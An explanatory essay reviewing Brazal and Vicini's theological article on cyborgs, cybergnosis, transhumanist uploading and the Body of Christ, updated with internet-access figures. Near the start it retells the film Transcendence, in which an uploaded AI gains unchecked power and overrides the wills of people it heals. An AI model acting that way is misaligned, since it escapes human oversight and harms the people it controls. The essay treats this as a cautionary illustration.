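# Agnes M. Brazal and Andrea Vicini on Cyborgs, Transhumanism and the Body of Christ

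## Who are Brazal and Vicini, and how do they see cyberculture?

Andrea Vicini is an Italian Jesuit priest, physician and bioethicist at Boston College. Agnes M. Brazal is a Filipina theologian who writes on gender, migration and the internet. In *Longing for Transcendence*, published in the journal *Theological Studies* in March of that year, Vicini and Brazal (2015) discuss how digital technology is changing ideas of the human body. They describe several of these ideas, criticise the hope that technology will one day abolish death, and propose a Christian image, the Body of Christ, as a better guide. By that image they mean the body of Jesus, the Eucharist, the church, and creation in its final fulfilment.

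The article draws on both theological anthropology, the study of what a human being is, and moral theology (which Catholics also call theological ethics), the study of how people should live. Vicini and Brazal move constantly between the two because they think any account of the human being implies a judgment about whose bodies matter.

### Two careers

Vicini was a doctor before he became a theologian. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), he received his medical degree from Bologna in 1986, entered the Jesuits the following year and qualified as a paediatrician in 1991. One of his early papers is about blood pressure in 219 obese children. His doctorate in theological ethics, from Boston College in 2000, used the Human Genome Project as its test case. He taught in Naples for eleven years before becoming an associate professor at Boston College in 2011. Shortly before his article with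 Brazal, he wrote about brain imaging in patients with severe disorders of consciousness, research into the H5N1 flu virus, and how to distribute scarce health care fairly.

Brazal holds two doctorates from Leuven and in 2015 was teaching at St. Vincent School of Theology in Quezon City. De La Salle University's profile *Brazal, Agnes M* lists her as the first coordinator of Ecclesia of Women in Asia, an association of Catholic women theologians, and as a founding member of the Catholic Theological Society of the Philippines. In 2003 she won an international essay prize for work on religious identity and migration.

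Brazal came to the subject of cyborgs through *Feminist Cyberethics in Asia* (2014), an anthology she edited with the Indian theologian Kochurani Abraham. Its stated aim is to study how cyberspace and Asian cultures shape each other, from ethical, feminist and religious perspectives and mainly within Catholic Christianity. The twelve chapters cover everyday subjects such as call-centre jobs, migrant women and their phones, high-school girls online, and faith apps. Christina Astorga called the book groundbreaking in a 2016 review in the journal *Horizons*. The 2015 article cites seven of the chapters, including Brazal's own on the spirituality of cyborgs. The title of the anthology's first part, "Exclusion, Inclusion and Collusion", also describes much of what the article says about cyberculture.

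*Longing for Transcendence* is the only journal article with Brazal listed in Vicini's CV of July 2023. Boston College's list of his books, articles and chapters, which stops in 2023, includes no other joint work by the two. Neither author says who wrote which part. Brazal may have written the pages on cyberculture, since their footnotes rely on her anthology, and Vicini the later pages on implants and enhancement, which are his area of expertise, but this is a guess.

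### A survey that begins at the cinema

The article surveys recent literature, with 89 footnotes in 18 pages. Many of its most striking sentences report other people's beliefs, and Brazal and Vicini may not give their own opinion until a paragraph later, or until the conclusion. The first third describes views of the human being in cyberculture, meaning the habits, beliefs and communities that grow up around computers and networks. The middle part deals with transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of human life through technology, and the last part with the Body of Christ. Brazal and Vicini call the devices themselves "cybertechnology", a term that covers everything from mobile phones to the internet. They chose it to distinguish their approach from that of the Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro, who had concentrated in 2011 on what the internet might do to theology.

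They open with a Hollywood film, *Transcendence* (2014), in which violent opponents of technology target Will Caster, an artificial intelligence expert played by Johnny Depp. Before he dies, his wife and a colleague copy his mind into an experimental computer. The uploaded Caster acquires unlimited power and uses it to make the blind see and the lame walk. But everyone he heals becomes part of his network, and he can override their wills. The extremists eventually save the planet from him. Vicini and Brazal take the plot as a warning that technology has taken the place of God, with its own promises of healing and resurrection, and that behind these promises lies a will to power that nobody can check.

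They also take the film's box-office failure to suggest that technological ways of transcending ourselves do not much appeal to people, "at least to moviegoers". This is thin evidence. Films fail for all sorts of reasons, and the failure of a film that presents uploading as a catastrophe hardly shows that people reject uploading. Brazal and Vicini are also inconsistent. Later in the article they cite the film's reception again as proof that people resist such technology, yet they also list "movies like Transcendence" among the things that make transhumanism more popular. The film works well enough as an illustration but should carry no weight as evidence of public opinion.

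Mobile phones are a more ordinary example, and they support the argument better. Ingrid Richardson, a media scholar whom Vicini and Brazal cite, studied how people absorb phones into their bodily life. Owners keep the phone close to the skin and engage with it through hearing, sight and touch. When they use it as a map, it gives them what the authors call a "God's eye view" of their surroundings. The question of where the body ends therefore arises even without implants, and Vicini and Brazal find three answers to it in cyberculture.

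### Leaving the body behind

One answer is that the body does not matter. Gnosticism, an ancient current of religious thought, holds that human beings once lived in a divine world, fell into the darkness of matter, and can free themselves through knowledge (in Greek, *gnosis*). Cybergnosis is a digital version of this belief, in which people find salvation by leaving the body for cyberspace. In *The Spirit in the Network*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2010) quotes Stef Aupers and Dick Houtman, who define it as moving the sacred into the digital realm out of a desire to overcome alienation, suffering and impotence. Vicini and Brazal say it flourished in the Silicon Valley of the early 1990s, where believers called the body "meat".

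Their main case is New Edge, a culture of spiritually minded technologists around San Francisco. Dorien Zandbergen (2011) studied it ethnographically in *New Edge*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden. Vicini and Brazal call New Edge a cybergnostic community that wanted to escape physical limitations, either through "re-embodiment" or by fleeing the bounds of the earth. The label is a little narrow, because the abstract of *New Edge* describes high-tech New Agers who refuse to accept that technoscience and spirituality exclude each other, which is a broader ambition than escaping the body. A person who hopes for re-embodiment also still wants a body, though a different one.

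Brazal and Vicini argue against cybergnosis by pointing to Second Life, an online world without physical constraints where users act through avatars, make friends, and build and sell virtual property. The sociologist Manuel Castells was struck by their "inability to create Utopia, even in the absence of institutional or spatial limitations". Aggression and rape occurred there too. Brazal and Vicini conclude that the internet can help people change themselves and their societies but is very far from a utopia, because people reproduce their structures of domination in the virtual world. They add the worry of Jean Baudrillard, the French theorist of simulation, that people may come to prefer the simulated world to the messier real one and use it as an alibi.

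A cybergnostic could object that Second Life doesn't show what a bodiless life would be like, because its residents never left their bodies. They logged off, ate and slept, and brought their embodied habits back the next day. This objection has some force against the claim that a bodiless life would be no better, but it doesn't support the Californian enthusiasts' belief that cyberspace is already a sacred place. In their conclusion, Brazal and Vicini reject any view that separates the body from the self or encourages flight from bodies that suffer. Coeckelbergh notes that some proposals to upload minds into computers fit the same gnostic pattern, and Brazal and Vicini's sharpest criticism is of the hope of immortality behind those proposals.

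### The human being as cyborg

In the second answer, by contrast, the machine has become part of the body. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined "cyborg", short for cybernetic organism, in 1960, when they proposed altering human bodies so that people could explore outer space. The word now covers anyone whose body contains a device that restores or improves a function. Vicini and Brazal cite an uncomfortable example from the Catholic ethicist James Keenan, the American military's research on artificial limbs, which greatly helps maimed veterans but is also used to develop future "supersoldiers".

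Brazal and Vicini use two ideas from the philosopher of technology Don Ihde to explain how a tool can become part of a person. The first is embodiment, in which a tool in use stops being an object in front of the user and becomes part of the user's body and identity. The second is interpretation, which Ihde calls the hermeneutical side of technology. They describe this as the tool becoming a lens through which a person experiences the world. The word "lens" is confusing here because people look through a lens without noticing it, which sounds like embodiment again. Hidekazu Kanemitsu (2019) explains Ihde's point better with the example of a thermometer, which gives a reading that someone has to interpret.

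Kanemitsu also describes two relations that Vicini and Brazal leave out. In the first, people deal with a machine as if it were another person, as when they withdraw cash from a machine instead of a bank teller. In the second, a machine such as a refrigerator runs in the background, shaping experience without drawing attention. Leaving out the relation to the machine as an "other" weakens their article, because it goes on to discuss robots, and people don't use a household robot as part of the body, like a limb, or read it like a thermometer.

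The main figure in this part is Donna Haraway, the feminist theorist whose "A Cyborg Manifesto" made the cyborg a political image. Haraway writes that the machine "is us, our processes, an aspect of our embodiment". Her argument, as Vicini and Brazal report it, starts from an old habit of identifying women's bodies with nature and mothering. A cyborg is a hybrid, so it has no pure nature for anyone to appeal to. Women who take up machines as their own can remake themselves beyond the limits society has set them, and Haraway hoped the image would help to blur the borders on which a racist, male-dominated capitalist order depends. Vicini and Brazal give examples in their footnotes, including indigenous women in the Zapatista rebellion in Mexico who used new media for their cause, and feminist groups who displayed their technical skill online to protest and organise.

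Haraway never thought the cyborg was liberating in itself. She wrote of "scary new networks" and an "informatics of domination", and she assigned intention and moral responsibility to the human part of the hybrid. She also did not share the transhumanist wish to be rid of flesh and pain. Vicini and Brazal agree with her caution and extend it to life online, where sexism, racism and class prejudice can persist in new forms. Pornography, paedophilia and hate sites flourish there, and white supremacists find recruits, although early users had expected anonymous communication to weaken racism.

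So Brazal and Vicini approve of the cyborg conditionally. They welcome it because it keeps the body in view, and they count Haraway's account among the "embodied" ones that show how closely people now live with their media. But they don't accept her hope as a prediction. Their examples show that many people can still enforce a boundary in practice after it has been blurred in theory. The examples don't settle whether the technology has on balance helped or harmed women, and a survey of this kind couldn't.

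### A spirit in the wires

The third view centers on the network itself. Coeckelbergh starts from an argument he attributes to others, that if a soul or spirit can emerge from the vast number of connections in a human brain, then perhaps one can emerge from those in the World Wide Web. Vicini and Brazal take three senses of "spirit" from his essay. The spirit *of* the network belongs to the internet as a whole. A spirit *in* the network emerges where particular people and things are joined. Individual people and things may also have spirits of their own.

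The middle sense draws on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who describes society as a web of "actants", human and nonhuman, that do things jointly. In Vicini and Brazal's example, a car's driver and mechanical parts produce the journey together. Critics of Latour object that this credits objects with intentions. His defenders answer that acting and intending are different, and that only humans intend. Vicini and Brazal report the exchange without taking sides. They are attracted to the idea that people and things in a network can join, separate and join again while each stays distinct, which they find lacking in the previous picture of the cyborg.

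Vicini and Brazal make Coeckelbergh sound more committed than he is. They write that he "defines" the spirit in these ways, but he says he is exploring the model, not defending it or any other. He also calls the network of humans and things neither Christian nor even humanist, because it puts people and objects on an equal footing. In mainstream Christian thought, he notes, the Spirit comes down from God and takes flesh in people, whereas the spirit of a network would rise from its connections. Vicini and Brazal want to use his model, so they need to explain how these two movements fit together, but they don't.

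They then compare the idea with East Asian animism, the belief that objects have spirits, drawing on Naho Kitano's *'Rinri'* (2006). Kitano set out to explain why Japanese society accepts robots so readily. In pre-modern Japan (the article has "ancient"), people often marked a tool with its owner's name and the date of its first use, when it was believed to take on a spiritual existence tied to its owner. This belief partly survives, as some people take their cars to a shrine at New Year to pray against accidents, and in December 2005 a robot company took its humanoid Kiyomori to a shrine to pray for the robot's safety. Kitano argues that a robot that serves one owner closely for years will likewise seem to have a spirit in harmony with the owner's, but only while the owner uses it.

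*Rinri* is the Japanese word for ethics, and Kitano translates it literally as the reasonable way to form order and keep human relationships in harmony. Vicini and Brazal repeat the part about harmony but omit Kitano's claim that it requires all people to know their place and status and keep to them, or face public shame. The omission is strange, given how alert they are to hierarchy. The history is also open to challenge. Kureha (呉羽) has criticised the whole theory of "techno-animism", according to which a religious background gives the Japanese a special affinity with artificial objects and an advantage in living alongside robots.

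Brazal and Vicini first describe this third view without judging it. They approve of it in their conclusion, where they place the spirit of and in the network beside Haraway's cyborg as a view that takes embodiment seriously.

### The people outside the network

Throughout their discussion of the cyborg, and again in the article's last pages, Vicini and Brazal raise the objection that a great many people are not in the network at all. They call these people the "nobodies", and borrow Castells's term "fourth world" for those, in cities as well as the countryside, whom information technology bypasses. They define the digital divide, the wider term, as people's unequal ability to use technology to better their lives, for economic, technical or social reasons. By this definition, someone with a connection can still be disadvantaged.

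It is easy to see why this troubles them more than anything else in cyberculture. If being human now means being joined to machines, then someone without the machines starts to drop out of the definition. The authors never put it quite so baldly, but they ask of cyborg society who is missing from it, and they want their own Christian image of the body to lead towards solidarity "by avoiding cyber-exclusion". (They do not put the question to the spirit in the network, where it would have been just as apt.)

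Brazal and Vicini report that in 2013 only 39 percent of the world's population was online, with access in North America almost four times that in Africa. Women in the developing world were nearly 25 percent less likely than men to use the internet. They predict that new services will go to people who already have fast connections, and that exclusion will become a structural feature of a global capitalism built on networks.

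The first figure is badly out of date. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, now puts the share of people online at 76 percent, which leaves 2 billion offline. According to ITU (2026), 93 percent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries. Low-income countries are therefore less connected today than the world as a whole was when Vicini and Brazal were writing. In Africa, the share was 36 percent according to ITU (2025).

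The gap between women and men has also narrowed, on average. Worldwide, 79 percent of men and 74 percent of women are online in 2026, so women are about 6 percent less likely than men to use the internet. The gap is wider in some regions. ITU's *Data show a lack of progress in closing the gender gap* (2025) put the ratio of women's use to men's at 0.86 in the Arab States and 0.78 in Africa, up from 0.70 in Africa in 2019. (ITU revises its past estimates each year, so small changes between editions mean little.) The closest match to the authors' second figure is in *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026), by GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade body. It reports that women in low- and middle-income countries are 12 percent less likely than men to use the internet on a phone, the main way of getting online there. The gap is 25 percent in South Asia and 26 percent in Sub-Saharan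 Africa. GSMA's measure is not identical to the authors', but those two regions are now roughly where the developing world as a whole stood in the article.

Brazal and Vicini's point still holds in a narrower form. In 2015 they could write as if most of humanity were shut out, but that would be wrong now. Their forecast was half right, because networks did reach the poor but the newest services mostly did not. Today 97 percent of the world's people live within range of at least a 3G signal. 5G, however, covers 86 percent of the population in high-income countries and 4 percent in low-income ones, and the average mobile broadband subscription in high-income countries carries about six times as much data. Price also still keeps people out. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1 percent of average national income per person, three times the level that ITU treats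 as affordable.

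## Why do they reject the transhumanist hope of immortality?

Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome ageing and, in the boldest version, death. Vicini and Brazal object partly because they think this hope rests on a mistaken idea of what a person is, and partly because they think it distracts medicine from the people who most need it. The first objection applies mainly to transhumanists who want to leave the body. The second applies more widely, but it is a weaker reason for calling the technology itself wrong.

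### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Vicini and Brazal begin with the mathematician John von Neumann. In *The Computer and the Brain*, published in 1958 after his death, he estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam credited him with the idea of a singularity. Vicini and Brazal describe the singularity as accelerating progress that leads to an artificial intelligence beyond human capacity and control. In their account, it will turn transhumans, people in transition, into posthumans.

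However, in the words they quote, Ulam mentions only the "ever accelerating progress of technology", and they take the quotation from a foreword by Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who has done most to popularise the Singularity. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, credits the idea to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1993 Vinge described a point at which machines more intelligent than humans start rapidly improving themselves, and human-directed history ends.

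Kurzweil bases his argument on exponential trends such as Moore's Law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months. He predicts that human and machine minds will merge by 2050. Until now, he says, people have died when their "hardware" gave out. Once a person's identity lies in a "mind file", that person will be software, and immortality will be "a matter of being sufficiently careful to make frequent backups". Software-based people will live on the web and project bodies when they want them, including some made of swarms of tiny robots.

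Strictly speaking, this isn't immortality, since someone who neglects the backups can still die. It also assumes that the copied file would be the person, which no trend in computing can establish. Even if machines outdid human beings at everything, it wouldn't follow that any human being had survived inside one.

Vicini and Brazal do not examine Kurzweil's reasons for that premise, perhaps because they rely on other writers' accounts of him. They take the passage about backups from the theologian Noreen Herzfeld and the one about life on the web from the Catholic ethicist Thomas Shannon. Their summary of his forecast for 2050 is in the words of Hughes, a transhumanist who is sceptical of the Singularity's believers. The quotations are genuine, but the reader gets Kurzweil's most provocative sentences without much of the argument around them.

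Kurzweil doesn't speak for the whole movement either. In the late 1980s its centre was the philosopher Max More's Extropy Institute in California, whose members blamed government regulation for slowing science. In 1998 Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+, to give transhumanism an academic footing. (The article calls both men British, but Bostrom is Swedish.) According to Hughes, only a minority of transhumanists expect the Singularity by 2050. The article's figure of about 5,000 transhumanists worldwide is close to Hughes's figure for the association's membership in 2007, so it probably counts only the association's members.

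Vicini and Brazal note that people often use "transhuman" and "posthuman" as synonyms, because the transhuman stage leads to the posthuman one, and they often do so themselves. Critical posthumanists would object. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter explains that they oppose humanism, especially its habit of setting humans radically apart from animals and machines, but do not want to replace human beings. He reserves the word "transhumanism" for people who look forward to a technological successor. The article's main source on transhumanism, Tirosh-Samuelson's *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012), also describes a cultural posthumanism that wants a more egalitarian world and draws on Haraway's cyborg. Vicini and Brazal distinguish Haraway from the transhumanists, yet they also write that posthumanists "seek the self-destruction of the embodied human", which is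 a bizarre description of posthumanists who draw on her work.

### Three assumptions

Vicini and Brazal criticise three transhumanist assumptions. One is that technology is inherently good and can solve every problem, so that "whatever can be done must be done". This wording, from the critic Matthew Eppinette, is too strong. Hughes reports that Bostrom published a paper in 2001 on the ways humanity might become extinct, and later created a research programme on global catastrophes at Oxford. The movement's own *Transhumanist FAQ*, which the article cites, has an entry on whether dangerous technologies should be banned.

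*The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* makes a better version of the criticism. Max More defines transhumanism as including the study of technology's dangers, but the book argues that he underplays his movement's faith that enhancement will do more good than harm, because an inquiry that found the opposite would seem to contradict the ideology. Bostrom's work on extinction does not answer this criticism.

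Another assumption is that people may reshape the body without limit, since human nature is only a "work in progress". The last is that each person alone decides which technologies to adopt and how to die, and answers to nobody else. Vicini and Brazal call this an "ethics of control".

These assumptions conflict, because if whatever can be done must be done, nobody is free to decline it. Vicini and Brazal put both in the same paragraph without noting the conflict, although they cite a paper about it, Bradshaw and ter Meulen (2010), *A Transhumanist Fault Line Around Disability*. It contrasts the views of the transhumanists James Hughes and Anders Sandberg on whether disabled people are obliged to enhance themselves. Its central term is "morphological freedom", the right to change one's body or leave it alone. A universal duty to enhance would require everyone to share transhumanist values,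 and it could be used to oppress those who don't.

Bradshaw and ter Meulen add that people are bad at imagining life in a different body. Sighted teachers misjudge what their partially sighted pupils experience, and we may understand an enhanced life about as well as chimpanzees understand ours. A person therefore needs a real chance to refuse a technology or have it removed. So some transhumanists emphasize duty and others freedom, and the article has combined their positions into a single view that few of them may hold.

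The evidence for the duty is also faulty. Vicini and Brazal write that for transhumanists there might be "a moral obligation to adopt enhancements", and cite Hughes. On the page they cite, Hughes attributes the obligation to some "bioliberals", academic bioethicists who defend enhancement, and says that they go one step further than the transhumanists. Other critics do find such a duty in transhumanist writing. *An Innate Despair*, for example, reads it into the introduction that Bostrom wrote with the bioethicist Julian Savulescu. So the charge may be fair to some transhumanists, but the passage from Hughes does not support it.

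### Pacemakers and uploaded minds

Vicini and Brazal do not object to machines inside the body. They accept pacemakers, heart valves, cochlear implants, artificial hips, insulin pumps and artificial hearts. With training and psychological support, a person can make such a device part of the body without becoming someone else. They acknowledge that some patients fear even an artificial hip is a Faustian bargain, in which they give up part of themselves for relief from pain.

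Uploading is a very different proposal, which Burdett and Leung (2023), in *The Machine in the Ghost*, describe as mapping the neural networks of a person's brain into a computer and then treating the copy as that person. Unlike a cochlear implant, an upload does not join a living body that goes on eating, ageing and remembering. Vicini and Brazal rely here on the theologian Michael DeLashmutt, who says that tools extend human agency but remain different in kind from human beings. Vicini and Brazal say the self can adapt to technology, "but only up to a point".

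They never say where that point lies, and a transhumanist could object. If a patient remains the same person after a device takes over from one damaged part of the brain, why not after the tenth device, or the last? Burdett and Leung recall the example of Otto, from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down in a notebook what other people would remember, and Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of his mind. If they are right, even a tool as simple as a notebook is hard to separate from its user.

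This is harder to maintain because Vicini and Brazal, in their account of the cyborg, accepted Don Ihde's view that a tool in use becomes part of a person's identity. Now they need the tool to stay distinct from the person. I think the two positions can be reconciled if any number of tools can become part of a person, so long as the person has a living body.

DeLashmutt mainly objects that posthumanists reduce a person's spirituality, materiality and sociality to patterns that a machine could decode and re-embody in any medium. This is accurate, and Kurzweil would hardly dispute it, but calling a view reductive does not show that it is false. The article leaves out a better-known objection, which is that a computer able to run one copy of a mind could run two, and two separate minds cannot both be the original person. Kurzweil's backups make this problem worse, since the purpose of a backup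 is to have more than one copy. Some defenders of uploading reply that survival doesn't require there to be only one of you.

Burdett and Leung get further by asking what transhumanists take information to be. They compare the transhumanist view to docetism, the early Christian heresy that Christ only seemed to have a body, because it treats matter as a mere covering for the real person. They contrast this with the view of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who writes "We are our information" but finds transhumanism full of fanciful claims. They liken his view to that of Thomas Aquinas, for whom the soul is the form of the body, the principle that makes this matter a particular human being. One can therefore hold that information makes us who we are without believing that it could leave the body and continue elsewhere. This helps Vicini and Brazal more than the word "reductionistic" does, because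 the two sides disagree about whether that separation is possible.

### Is transhumanism a religion?

Burdett and Leung also call the transhumanist view gnostic because it treats information as a divine spark that uploading would release from matter. Transhumanists tend to reject such comparisons. Max More, for example, says his philosophy "rejects faith, worship, and the supernatural". Burdett and Leung answer that the realm of pure information still serves as a heaven, and they quote David Pearce on the need to engineer paradise ourselves.

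Horváth and Lovász (2026), in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, are warier of the label, complaining that sweeping talk of modern "gnosticism" erases the differences between movements. They prefer Boris Rähme's distinction between moderate transhumanists, who support existing technologies and gradual improvement, and "profuse" ones, who speculate about hypothetical technologies. Tirosh-Samuelson calls transhumanism as a whole a secular faith, whereas Rähme calls it a secular ideology because most transhumanists don't believe in anything supernatural. Horváth and Lovász think it can function as a religion when it gives people religious experiences. They cite a Mormon transhumanist who remembers a difficult birth with love for the machines that gave life to mother and son. In a 2007 survey that Hughes reports, only about a third of the World Transhumanist Association's members claimed some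 religion or spirituality, while two-thirds were atheists, agnostics or otherwise non-theist.

The gnostic label fits uploading well enough, but not the wish to live to 200 in a healthy body, which if anything shows attachment to the body. Vicini and Brazal mention longer life and "virtual cybernetic immortality" in the same sentence, but their argument against escaping the body applies only to the second. The wish to overcome death can't be the fault in itself either, since Christians hope for the resurrection of the body.

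### Healing and improving

Bioethicists usually judge new medical technology by asking whether it is therapy, which restores a lost capacity, or enhancement, which improves a normal one. Therapy generally needs no special defence. Vicini and Brazal find the idea of enhancement troublesome in both theory and practice, and they doubt that the distinction helps against transhumanists, who advocate reshaping body and mind regardless of whether a change counts as therapy or enhancement.

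That is a good reason to expect the distinction not to persuade transhumanists, but it doesn't show that the distinction is wrong. Some transhumanists care about it enough to attack it. *Exploring Nano-Ethics*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Hughes and Bostrom founded, argues that nobody can separate healing from enhancement without drawing an arbitrary line between the healthy and the sick. Ordinary cases give this some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* lists eyeglasses among familiar enhancements, though most people who wear them would say they were correcting a defect. Ageing is even harder to classify, because a drug that slowed it would be therapy if ageing is a disease and enhancement if it isn't.

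Vicini and Brazal lose the simplest reason to accept a cochlear implant and hesitate over something more ambitious when they set the distinction aside. They must rely instead on their account of how a person incorporates a device, and that account would permit many enhancements. They don't say whether they would allow an implant for seeing in the dark, which might become part of the body as smoothly as one that restores hearing.

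### Food, housing and microchips

Their social objection begins with the bioethicist Tom Koch, who says there is "no doubt" that adequate food, proper housing and universal medical care would advance human potential more than any microchip or genetic programme. He is probably right about the world as it stands. But his point concerns what a government should pay for first, and a low-priority enhancement can still be morally innocent. The same point would count equally against artificial hearts, which Vicini and Brazal accept.

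IEET's paper responds badly to a similar objection, that enhancing a privileged few may misuse resources while treatable diseases persist. It accuses the critic of not wanting healthy people to benefit from medicine, when the critic was worried about who should have priority.

Vicini and Brazal also claim that transhumanists ignore the social causes of health. *Reframing Human Enhancement* (2017) gives this claim some support. It finds that the dominant ideas of enhancement, including transhumanist ones, focus on high-tech changes to individuals, and it argues for a more inclusive idea. If better nutrition counted as an enhancement, Koch's list would differ less in kind from the transhumanists' than he supposes.

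The charge is not true of all transhumanists, though, and the evidence was in the article's own footnotes. Hughes describes a left wing of "technoprogressives", who debated with libertarians whether fair access to enhancement requires universal health care. In his surveys of the World Transhumanist Association between 2003 and 2007, left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. The *Transhumanist FAQ* has entries on whether only the rich will benefit and whether people should concentrate on current problems instead. In *Defining Disability in an Age of Enhancement*, Hughes (2010) also credits disability studies with popularising the "social model", which holds that barriers come as much from society's refusal to accommodate people as from their physical limitations.

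Hughes is an interested party, and a FAQ entry is not a policy. His own history of the movement also gives the critics some support. He writes that in 2009 libertarians and believers in the Singularity campaigned to take over the association's board, pushed out the left, and came to dominate the movement with the billionaire Peter Thiel's money. The charge of social neglect may therefore fit the most influential transhumanists better than the association's members.

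Vicini and Brazal's remaining worry is unequal access, which extends their concern with the digital divide. They expect the transhuman transformation to reach only those who can get the tools, and they cite the theologian Elaine Graham's warning that its vision of humanity may leave some people out altogether. Hughes's side would answer that health services should then provide the tools to everyone. That is a reasonable reply for a drug or an implant, but Vicini and Brazal would reject uploading even if it were free.

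## How does the Body of Christ guide their view of technology?

Vicini and Brazal would refuse uploading even if everyone could have it, so they need a reason beyond fairness. They look for one in what Christians mean by "body", and quote the theologian David Cunningham, who thinks Christians should learn the word's meaning above all from the Body of Christ.

Vicini and Brazal use "Body of Christ" to mean both the body of Jesus, who died on a cross and, Christians believe, rose again, and the Eucharist, the rite of bread and wine that Catholics believe become Christ's body and blood. They also use it for the church, whose members Paul compared to the parts of a single body, and for creation in its final fulfilment. From these meanings they draw the themes of embodiment, sacramentality, difference and solidarity. Their discussion takes about three pages, so much of it is a sketch.

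### The wounds of the risen Christ

On embodiment, Vicini and Brazal say that Christians should oppose any idea of the body that splits it from the whole self. They present the crucified Jesus as a challenge to people who want to escape suffering by fleeing into the internet or creating the posthuman. To keep this from turning into praise of pain, they follow the Catholic theologian Edward Schillebeeckx, for whom neither Jesus' suffering nor anyone else's is in itself God's will. They say that God is present in the struggles of the "nobodies" to free themselves.

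Christ's risen body matters to Brazal and Vicini because, in John's Gospel, it still bears the marks of the nails. They read these as a sign that he remains in solidarity with people who suffer. They also cite Pope Francis, who in *Evangelii gaudium* (2013) warned against a "purely spiritual Christ, without flesh and without the cross" and urged Christians to risk meeting others face to face.

All of this is a reason to distrust the wish to escape other people, but not everyone who uses technology has that wish. A migrant worker who calls her children from abroad is hardly running away from anyone, and a housebound patient may go online to find other people.

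### Christ in the cyborg

Sacramentality is the idea that material things can make God present. Vicini and Brazal take from the ecological theologian Sallie McFague the belief that Christ is present in all bodies, and they add, "therefore even cyborgs". In the Eucharist, matter becomes holy. The theologian Elaine Graham, whom they quote, extends this to things people make, which can reveal the sacred just as natural things can. She could have cited bread and wine, which are made by people. Vicini and Brazal also borrow Coeckelbergh's description of communion as taking another body into one's own, and suggest that it can symbolise the fusion of a person with a device. The analogy is loose, because a pacemaker becomes part of the patient, whereas Christians who take communion hope to become part of Christ.

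Brazal had already worked on this theme in "A Cyborg Spirituality and Its Theo-Anthropological Foundation", the last chapter of *Feminist Cyberethics in Asia*. She first presented it as a paper in Kuala Lumpur in November 2011, and the organisers worked with Vicini and others to relay it by Skype to five American universities and colleges. The 2015 article cites the chapter to support the claim that the Spirit of Christ can animate the cyborg, understood as a network of relations, if people of good will promote inclusion and peace.

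If Christ is present in all bodies, he is also present in the "supersoldier" with military limbs, so his presence can't count in favour of the limbs. Vicini and Brazal can therefore criticise a use of technology only by asking whether the relations around it are just.

Graham (2021), in *Cyborg or Goddess*, has since found sacramental thinking in Haraway herself, even though Haraway calls herself anti-Catholic and wrote that she would rather be a cyborg than a goddess. Graham points out that Haraway refuses to separate matter from meaning, and that she gave a Christlike role, with a crown of thorns, to a laboratory mouse engineered for breast cancer research. So the sacramental thinking that Vicini and Brazal bring to the cyborg is not foreign to it. However, Graham also quotes Kurzweil, who considers freeing thought from its biological form "an essentially spiritual quest", so people can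 find the sacred in uploading a mind as readily as in an artificial limb.

Vicini and Brazal therefore need two themes to judge technology. Sacramentality lets them accept the cyborg, whose body incorporates a machine, and embodiment gives them grounds to reject cybergnosis, which seeks to leave the body behind.

### An unequal supper

Vicini and Brazal treat difference and solidarity together. In Galatians 3:27–28, Paul tells the baptised that there is no longer Jew or Greek, slave or free, male and female, because they are all one in Christ. Vicini and Brazal take him to mean that such differences remain but no longer determine anyone's worth. They also draw on Paul's rebuke to the Christians of Corinth, where the better-off went ahead with their own supper and got drunk while others went hungry. Vicini and Brazal see the digital divide as the same kind of disorder.

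Vicini and Brazal draw support from "Ethics in Internet" (2002), by the Pontifical Council for Social Communications, then the Vatican's media department. The council called closing the digital divide, including between women and men, a matter of justice and a responsibility of public institutions. It wanted free information and services for all, in many languages. Vicini and Brazal add that Pope John Paul II had asked for the weaker groups in society to help produce media content and shape communication policy. His request is more relevant today than the call for access, since most people are now online but many still have little say over what they find there.

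The example of the supper doesn't apply directly to the internet, because the Corinthians belonged to one congregation and were sharing a sacred meal, whereas internet users have made no such commitment to each other. The council's appeal to justice fills this gap, but it would do so without the Corinthian example. Comparing a society to a body also doesn't make its members equal. The Roman historian Livy tells of a senator who used the comparison to persuade rebellious commoners that the limbs must go on feeding the belly. Paul used it for the opposite purpose in 1 Corinthians 12, where he says that the parts of the body that seem weaker are indispensable. Vicini and Brazal don't cite this verse, though it would have served them better than either of the passages they chose.

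### An implant and an upload

Vicini and Brazal never apply all four themes to a single case, so the following example is not theirs. Suppose a stroke has left a woman unable to speak, and surgeons offer to place electrodes in her brain that will pick up the signals for speech, so that a computer can voice her words.

Embodiment gives her no reason to refuse the implant. She isn't leaving her body, and if suffering is not God's will, she has no duty to bear her silence as a cross. What Vicini and Brazal say about sacramentality also implies that the electrodes would not make Christ any less present in her. But he is equally present without them, so his presence can't be a reason to operate. Her doctors need the usual premises of medical ethics, such as her consent and a likely benefit that justifies brain surgery. The theme of difference implies that a patient who prefers a spelling board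 has the same standing as one who accepts the implant.

Solidarity is harder to apply. Paul told the Corinthians to wait for one another. Taken literally, this would stop surgeons from treating anyone until they could treat everyone, so no new treatment would begin. Vicini and Brazal can't want that, since they accept artificial hearts. Solidarity does imply a general duty to widen access. But how quickly to do so, and which other patients may lose out, depends on a theory of how to ration health care, which they leave to "further reflection" in a footnote.

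Now suppose the woman asks for an upload instead. Vicini and Brazal would say no, because she would be discarding her body. But according to the *Transhumanist FAQ*, an upload could have a simulated body with the same sensations. To answer this, Vicini and Brazal need the premise that a person is a particular living organism that no substitute can replace, however lifelike. The cross doesn't supply that premise. It counts against a wish to escape suffering, but this woman may want the upload so she can go on looking after her children.

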